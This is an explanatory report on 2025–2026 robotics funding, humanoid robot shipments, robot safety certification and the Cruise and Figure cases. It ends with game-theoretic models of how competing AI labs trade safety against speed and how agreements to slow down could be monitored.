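Robotics funding then jumped to $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, according to later F-Prime figures reported in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16 billion of that in one round. Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, which develop robot foundation models, raised $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively.

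Robotics companies raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures reported in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. Crunchbase excludes defence. Its figures also show that Chinese companies raised $13.2 billion over nine months and American companies raised $12.1 billion (Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la robotique s’envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026)).

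These sums are still small compared with spending on AI models. Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 raised more than F-Prime expects the whole robotics industry to raise that year. Investors are also funding larger rounds rather than more of them. About four fifths of the money is in rounds of $100 million or more, and F-Prime found that early rounds had been flat for five years. In the patent race example, adding a second lab considerably shortened the wait for an invention, even without rivalry, so putting ten times as much money into the same few robot companies should speed up development less than one would expect from the totals.

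### Factory robots by country

Venture funding is a poor guide to industrial robots, the mechanical arms that weld, paint and move parts, because established makers such as Japan's FANUC and Switzerland's ABB pay for most of their research from sales. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, counts installations rather than funding.

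| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% |

Chinese makers sold 55% of the robots installed in China, down from 57% in 2024. Their sales there grew by 15%, which implies that foreign makers' sales grew by about a quarter. The federation expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029. That is about 7% growth a year from its 2026 forecast, far slower than the growth in funding.

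### Humanoid shipments and company targets

Research firms give different counts of humanoid robots for 2025. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Counterpoint Research reported a higher figure in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000.

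Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The highest estimate comes from a Chinese industry alliance, which has an interest in reporting a large number, but even the lowest exceeds every estimate for all of 2025. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year to more than 38,000 (Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026)). Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the humanoids in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

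The companies' targets are much higher.

| Company | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 40,000–50,000 robots in 2026 | About 14,300 humanoids by September |
| UBTech (China) | 5,000 of its Walker S model in 2026 | About 1,000 humanoids of all models by June |
| Tesla (United States) | One million Optimus robots a year | Shipments due in 2027 |

The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports AgiBot's target. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, and accounted for 28.8% of third-quarter shipments, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. On these figures, AgiBot would have to ship more than five times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third to reach even 40,000, unless its target includes machines that Counterpoint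 doesn't count as humanoids.

Pre-orders are weaker evidence than shipments, because a customer may cancel a pre-order or may never have paid for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, reports that the British start-up Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders and that the German manufacturer Bosch is due to build the robots.

Few of the humanoid robots shipped so far do ordinary work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and about 19% went to guiding visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Factories install about 75 times as many conventional industrial robots in six months.

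### Training data and hardware

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written. A robot that folds shirts needs data on what its cameras captured, how its joints moved and how hard its fingers pressed. Nobody previously had a reason to collect such data on a large scale.

One way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records data. If an operator records six useful hours a day for 250 days a year, collecting a million hours in one year would take about 670 operators. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the data would cost $50 million. A company that has raised a billion dollars can afford that, but it still has to build the robots, hire the operators and find enough different kitchens and factories for them to work in. The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours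 of such data and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, its collection would double in 27 weeks and double again in about another year.

Simulation turns computing power into practice for robots much more directly. A data centre can run thousands of virtual robots at once, and their falls cause no damage. Developers have taught robots to walk and balance this way. Simulating a hand in contact with cloth or a tangled cable is much harder, and a robot that learns from a poor simulation may fail in the real world. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says future progress depends on good training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

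Robots can also record data while they work for customers. This data is the most realistic and includes rare mistakes, but a company cannot collect much of it until its robots are useful. Experience also makes installation faster. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running at one factory, and one or two weeks for each later copy.

Hardware adds delays that extra money can't easily remove. Suppose a company needs four months to redesign a robot's hand, get the parts made and test how they wear. With three times the budget it could try three designs at once, but it would still have to wait four months before it could use the results in the next design. Companies in China have an advantage here because they can get most parts nearby. An expert in an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026) credited the country's deep supply of components with lowering costs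 and speeding up commercialisation.

### A learning curve for humanoids

Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. They waste fewer parts, automate more steps and buy components in bulk. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which each doubling of cumulative output (all the units ever made) cuts the cost of the next unit by a fixed percentage:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output / starting output)^(−b)

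If the cost falls 20% with each doubling, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. Suppose the industry has made 50,000 humanoids and the next one costs $50,000 to build.

| Cumulative output | Cost of the next robot | Time to the next doubling at 64,000 robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $50,000 | 9 months |
| 100,000 | $40,000 | 19 months |
| 200,000 | $32,000 | About 3 years |
| 400,000 | $25,600 | About 6 years |

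The last column uses the third-quarter pace of 16,000 robots. If annual production stays constant, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, so costs fall quickly only while annual production keeps growing. IDC forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. If shipments grew steadily to that level from 50,000 in 2026, cumulative output would double about four times, and the cost would fall by 60%. If each doubling reduced the cost by only 10%, the total reduction would be 35%.

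Investors can cover a company's losses while it moves along this curve. If customers will pay no more than $32,000 per robot, a company in this example would lose money on each of the next 150,000 robots, about $950 million in total, before it could make a profit. Without investors it might never reach that point, so funding can have a large effect on manufacturing costs.

The same arithmetic helps in judging company forecasts. Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, estimates that the robot costs $10 to $12 an hour to run and projects $2 to $3 at larger scale, according to *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026). If all of the saving came from a 20% learning curve, Agility would need roughly 100 times its present cumulative output. Beer discounts the company's figures because it published them on the way to a stock market listing.

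The 20% figure is an assumption, and humanoid makers redesign their products so often that some of their experience may not carry over to the next model. Lower prices also speed up adoption without making the robots themselves more capable. They speed up research mainly by putting more robots where they can collect data.

### What general AI models contribute

Robotics also benefits from investment in other areas of AI, so the resources behind it are larger than its own funding. Models trained on text and images can already recognise objects and plan steps, and a robot company can build on them without paying for the original training.

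In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. This was real factory work, but on a narrow task the companies had chosen. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 picks in a shift would fail about 40 times, and if failures are independent, its chance of 20 successes in a row is 44%. Some failures matter little, because somebody can pick up a dropped part in seconds, but a jammed production line might cost more than the robot saves.

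In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance alone could move the score by about ten percentage points either way. The simulation also left out worn gears, slippery packaging and people who walk into the robot's path. The result is good evidence that spending on general models also improves robot planning and control, but it doesn't show how well any of these models would run a physical robot.

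AI models for robots are also growing. They typically had between 500 million and 7 billion parameters in mid-2025, according to Deloitte, and by December 2026 Amazon was running one with 62 billion on 500 robots. Larger models make compute more important in robotics. But a robot that is losing its balance needs a response within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can use for balance.

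### China's crowded market

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies. It warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research.

The learning curve partly supports this warning. If ten companies split the market equally and each learns only from its own production, each has made a tenth as many robots as a single producer would have, and its costs per robot are about twice as high. In practice the difference is smaller because the companies buy motors and gears from some of the same suppliers, which learn from all their customers' orders.

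China also has about 150 humanoid companies, but two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Even if the other Chinese companies had shipped all the rest, they would have averaged about 40 robots each in those six months. A company that ships so few robots gains little manufacturing experience and collects little data, and its engineers would probably achieve more at a larger one.

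Still, the leaders seem to face real competition. AgiBot's share fell from 43% in the first half to under 29% in the third quarter, while UBTech rose to third place. A planner who had closed most of the smaller companies in 2024 might well have closed one that is now catching up. Competition has probably made Chinese humanoids cheaper and brought them to market sooner. But companies improve what their customers pay for, and most of these customers have wanted a robot that performs, teaches or greets visitors, so this competition may do little to improve a robot's ability to assemble a gearbox.

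### Unitree's share listing

Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) when it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. Unlike many robot companies, it was already profitable, with net income of about 113 million yuan in one quarter. At that rate it would have needed more than 13 years to earn what it raised, so the money could plausibly speed up its research and production. But investors were eager to fund Chinese robotics in 2026, so Unitree might have raised a similar amount privately.

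Unitree's share price is a weaker guide to its resources. The shares more than quintupled on the first day and by September 21 had fallen 55% from their peak, but neither change affected the cash Unitree received, because it had already sold its new shares. Its quarterly revenue grew by 70% while its profit fell by 17%. Price competition, higher research spending or the cost of expansion could each explain why profit fell as revenue grew, and each would affect the pace of development quite differently.

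### SoftBank and ABB's robotics business

In October 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy ABB's robotics division for $5.375 billion. SoftBank wanted to combine ABB's machines with AI, according to Kinghorst (2026) in *Japanese SoftBank acquires robotics arm of ABB to create super AI*. ABB dropped its plan to list the division as a separate company.

On November 4, 2026, SoftBank received notice that Chinese security reviewers had prohibited it from buying ABB Robotics' business in China. Neither company has said how this affects the rest of the deal (EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026)). Talks were still going on two weeks later, according to Le Fil Robotique.

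SoftBank's planned purchase of ABB's robotics business has probably slowed the business slightly so far, if it has had any effect. For more than a year its managers have not known who will own it, which makes large investments harder to approve. If SoftBank completes the purchase without the Chinese operations, the business will have no operations in the country that installs more than half of the world's new robots. SoftBank's money could still help its research, but the business would have fewer robots to learn from.

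### Amazon and Covariant

In August 2024, Amazon hired three founders and about a quarter of the employees of Covariant, a California start-up that made software that lets warehouse robot arms pick up objects they have never encountered before. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robot foundation models. Covariant continued serving customers under new leadership.

Amazon's deal with Covariant is the one most likely to have sped up development. Covariant depended on its customers' robots for data, while Amazon operates more than a million robots in its own warehouses and can afford much larger training runs. Amazon's 62-billion-parameter robot model may have come out of the deal, but Amazon already employed many robotics researchers and could have built such a model without Covariant's team. But Covariant's other customers lost the founders' help, and in December 2025 Amazon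 put one of the founders, Pieter Abbeel, in charge of research on its general frontier models, so some of the talent it acquired for robotics now has other work.

### The lawsuit against Figure

A humanoid robot can injure people who are merely standing nearby. In September 2025, the American humanoid maker Figure dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, days after what he describes as his most direct safety complaints. He sued the company that November. His complaint alleges that he warned executives its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. It also alleges that Figure showed investors a safety plan he had written, then weakened the plan after they invested.

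Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the allegations falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court. The complaint gives one side of an employment dispute, and Gruendel, who says he was punished for raising concerns, has reasons to present them as serious. The claim about the safety plan should be among the easier ones to check, because Figure and its investors would have copies of the documents.

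If that claim is true, it shows a limit to what investors can do for safety. They evidently cared enough about safety for Figure to show them a plan, but they had much less influence after they invested. Figure is the most valuable robotics start-up, at $39 billion, and has told The Robot Report (2026) that it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024. According to F-Prime, Figure's pilot at a BMW factory amounted to 1,250 hours of work. Figure's valuation is so far ahead of its deployments that it is under pressure to deploy more robots quickly, whether or not Gruendel's account is right.

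### Safety standards for robots that balance

Factories have long made industrial robots safe by separating them from people and cutting the power when something goes wrong. Without power, an arm bolted to the floor brakes and stays where it is, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

A humanoid could kneel or sit before switching off, but this takes time and depends on motors and software that may have just failed. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't solve this problem, even after a major update in 2025. ISO has been drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. Without a settled standard, each maker has to persuade customers, insurers and inspectors separately that its robots are safe. Agility has kept its Digit robot in areas that people don't enter while it is working, which is safer but gives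 up much of the advantage of a human-shaped machine.

A standard could speed up deployment because developers would know which tests to pass, and careless competitors would find it harder to save money by skipping them. If regulators wrote it too early, though, it might favour today's designs and make better ones harder to certify.

### What happened to Cruise

An injury can affect the pace of development, as happened at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023 Californian regulators let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities and had told investors it could reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025.

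On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi programme in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

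The accident alone might not have ended Cruise. A law firm that investigated for the company blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and in 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Competition with Waymo may have contributed to Cruise's haste, but General Motors also wanted returns on a very expensive project, and a company without rivals could have hidden the same facts.

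Waymo continued to expand and in early 2026 raised money at a valuation of $126 billion. F-Prime considers it the only self-driving company in the West with meaningful deployments. The industry continued to progress without Cruise, but it had one fewer serious competitor. Cruise's rushed expansion probably delayed its own robotaxis far more than a slower one would have.

### Why certification delays deployment more than research

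Researchers can let a robot fall over hundreds of times in a laboratory, provided nobody is within reach. A customer needs evidence that the robot will almost never hurt anyone, and collecting that evidence takes time even when nothing goes wrong. If a robot works for n hours without injuring anybody, then at 95% confidence its injury rate is below about

3 / n per hour

To support a claim of less than one injury per million hours, a company needs three million hours without an injury. This takes seven and a half years with 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, or nine months with 1,000 robots. Even if no one had been injured during Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW, that would only have ruled out a rate higher than about one injury in 420 hours. Companies can use fences, speed limits and tests of individual parts to reach an acceptable level of risk sooner, but these restrict what the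 robot may do.

Updates make the problem worse. A lab can replace a language model whenever it has a better one, but if a robot maker changes the model that controls an arm, some of the earlier safety evidence for that arm may no longer apply. One solution is to keep a simple, separate safety system that limits force and speed whatever the main model does, so the company can update that model more freely. This works less well for a humanoid, because suddenly limiting its leg motors could make it fall.

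Liability makes customers and makers more cautious. A warehouse that saves a few dollars an hour with a humanoid could lose years of savings to a single injury claim, and a start-up with one product could lose its whole business. These costs hardly affect laboratories, so research can continue at nearly full speed while deployment is delayed. But the delay eventually slows research too, because a company that can't put 1,000 robots into ordinary workplaces can't collect the data they would have recorded and has to pay for more teleoperation and simulation instead.

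## Why rivals choose more speed than they would together

When a humanoid robot injures a bystander, its maker bears most of the cost, but some AI researchers worry that one company's system could cause a catastrophe that also ruins its rivals and the public. The patent races described earlier do not include this danger. When rivals share this danger, each has a reason to move faster than they would if they decided together.

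### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

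A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams all choose the same s, and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

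s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the calculated safety level s is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If the teams chose the safety level s together, they would choose 1, the maximum. The most skilled team wins at any shared level of safety, so cutting precautions equally would add danger without changing who wins.

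The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

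Knowledge of skill adds danger because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate. If everyone's skill is public, a leader with a narrow lead also has to cut precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually add danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is then 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

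In the model, the teams choose once and can't react to each other, and the model doesn't include when the AI arrives. It therefore explains why rivals take fewer precautions but not how much sooner they finish.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, the economist Li Gan adds time to the problem by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

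Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so 0.1 corresponds to about 10% and 1.39 to 75%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

The other quantities are:

- N, the number of labs.
- r, the discount rate, which measures how much value a payoff loses if it arrives a month later.
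- κ (kappa), the advantage of arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, against any one rival, by e^κ.
- π (pi), the prize as a share of everything the labs will be worth at the end. The labs keep the remainder whoever wins.
- V, the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers taking an extra month. Each lab's research causes one Nth of the danger, so this lab's delay lowers cumulative hazard by only V/N. Waiting costs it a fraction r of its expected value. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. It accepts the delay only if

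V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three labs, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. They add up to 8.25%, so the labs refuse another month of delay unless it would cut cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe started at 75%, that cut would lower it to about 73%.

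If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, all the labs arrive together, so a delay doesn't affect who wins the prize. Together they also count all of the danger, while each racing lab counts only a third of it. Under the rule, they accept a month's delay whenever V exceeds r, which is 0.25%. Racing labs therefore demand 33 times as much safety for each month they give up.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
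|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The results under a common rule are the same for two labs as for three, because the condition V > r doesn't depend on the number of labs.

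A research share of 0.06% would still allow substantial research eventually, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, compute would have grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it would be more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. This growth also explains why smaller cuts have modest effects. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

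### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that uses them "for the sake of example", not as forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how large the reward for speed would have to be for labs to knowingly race despite so much danger, but it can't test whether a commercial prize makes real labs race.

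If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the effects are all smaller than in the higher-risk case. Racing labs accept a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by 1.7 points, about seven times the cut required under a common rule. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, to about 4%, compared with a drop of 69 points in the higher-risk case. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the common rule would lengthen the takeoff period to about 48 months.

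Gan's explanation works only if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is above about 12%. Below that, impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would be enough to make labs spend more than half of their compute on research, even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, though an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that covers every possible future.

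Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month is about 3% a year, which is low for a company. At 1% a month, labs under a common rule would require four times as much added safety to accept each month of delay, so they would choose to go faster.

The share of the extra risk that comes from the prize depends on which cause is removed first. In the 75% case, if arriving first stopped helping a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each lab first had to count the losses its research imposes on the others, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaging the two orders attributes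 65% of the reduction to the prize in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

### Adding a lab, or removing one

Each lab is less willing to wait when there are more labs. In Gan's example, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four. The required cut rises because each lab causes a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

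This assumes that a new lab leaves the total danger unchanged at any given speed. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, an extra rival can make the others do less research, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. It also assumes that each new lab has its own full supply of compute. A real lab might take chips from the others, which would slow them down.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

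An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might do that. Suppose advanced AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 200, and is otherwise worth 100 to the firm that builds it. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 20 (60 − 80), so it wouldn't build it. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50 (30 − 80). Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

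In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. More resources make the AI less likely to cause a disaster when it arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, and more likely if it is above. If only a few firms were competing, a limit on investment could therefore slow development and still make the eventual system less safe.

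### One lab's restraint

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cut its research share to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, the rivals would finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If only one lab cut the share of its compute used for capability work to 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be 65%. If all three did so, it would be 40%, and Gan's takeoff period would lengthen to about 33 months. AI Futures Project proposes about the same limit for all companies. They would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability work.

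When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. If one of N labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times that amount with three labs and more than 15 times with five. The slowdown improves each rival's chance of winning. If the prize is very large, a rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe and less need to hurry, but if the prize is smaller, it sees a better opportunity to pull ahead.

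Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, their model implies that competitors should slow down when one company makes a convincing commitment to safety, and that all of the companies can end up better off. Each lab would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed, so an announcement that a lab can quietly withdraw wouldn't be enough.

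### When rivals can see each other stop

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to permanently stop advancing their technology. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, but each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

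At some level of technology, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that level, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

Slow detection can undo this. While its rival hasn't noticed, a firm that has stopped loses business and still faces the danger of the rival's research. Racing forever can then sustain itself if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

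rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the discount rate, λ (lambda) is the hazard rate of disaster, α (alpha) is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β (beta) is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh set r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If time is measured in years, endless racing can persist only if it takes more than 15 years, on average, to detect that a firm has stopped.

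That requirement is very lenient, because racing firms in this example expect a disaster within about a year and would gain a lot by stopping. With a hazard rate of 0.51, the average detection delay would have to be under about five years. Even so, slow detection alone seems a weak explanation for a race between firms that agree the danger is this high.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With the original values and an average detection delay of more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race forever. With a delay between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race forever. Each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, and it loses less by waiting when it can detect a stop sooner. With a delay under about seven months, stopping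 first is worthwhile because the other firm would find out soon enough.

Better monitoring can therefore make cooperation harder before it makes it easier, but only when trust is very low. In the same example, the problem disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

### Hidden progress inside the labs

A permanent stop is an extreme choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. The firms are in danger only while the more advanced one is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

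The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race when capability and safety start out level. With α and β defined as before, there are three possibilities.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

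The factor 1 − g measures how much faster a racing firm advances than a pacing one. If both race, each firm gains α in profit from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so together they benefit from racing only while the hazard is below the lower limit. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the hazard with its own gain, α, and keeps racing up to the higher limit. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to pace alone.

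In this middle case, a firm prefers to pace if it expects its rival to pace, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing whatever its rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, also disputes the usual label. The difference matters for policy because firms in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties, while firms in the middle case may need only good reason to believe each other. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. That fits the middle case, although they had nothing to lose by saying so.

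Labs use new models internally before they release them, which makes it harder to trust a rival's promise. Suppose rivals see a lab's progress six months late, and safety advances at half of top speed. A lab that breaks the agreement can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rivals react, and it keeps that lead even if they then race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. When danger is low, pacing fails however quickly rivals see each other's progress. When danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because even a secret lead isn't worth the risk.

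They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. But the evaluators would have to report quickly and cover every competitor, and their findings would reassure rivals much less if the company being evaluated could redact them.

For rival countries, a pause in AI development becomes riskier the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that two countries pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A follower that would need 12 months to catch a stopped leader at the start of the pause would need less than six after two years. Deterring cheating therefore takes increasingly intensive monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. These dates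 depend on the payoffs assumed for each country, but a pause that also limited the growth of compute would plausibly last longer.

### What to make public

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. The two papers study different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can slow down in return. A regulator could therefore publish how much compute each lab uses for capability research, but not how close each lab is to its next breakthrough.

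Publishing the research itself has a different effect. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, so the prize term κ(N − 1)π would disappear from the condition. Each lab's work would also move the others forward and add to the danger at all of them. Each lab would therefore take into account all the danger it caused, and the term Nr would fall to r.

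Partial publication has a weaker effect, because a lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start on each discovery. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Full publication would make dangerous methods available to anyone with enough chips.

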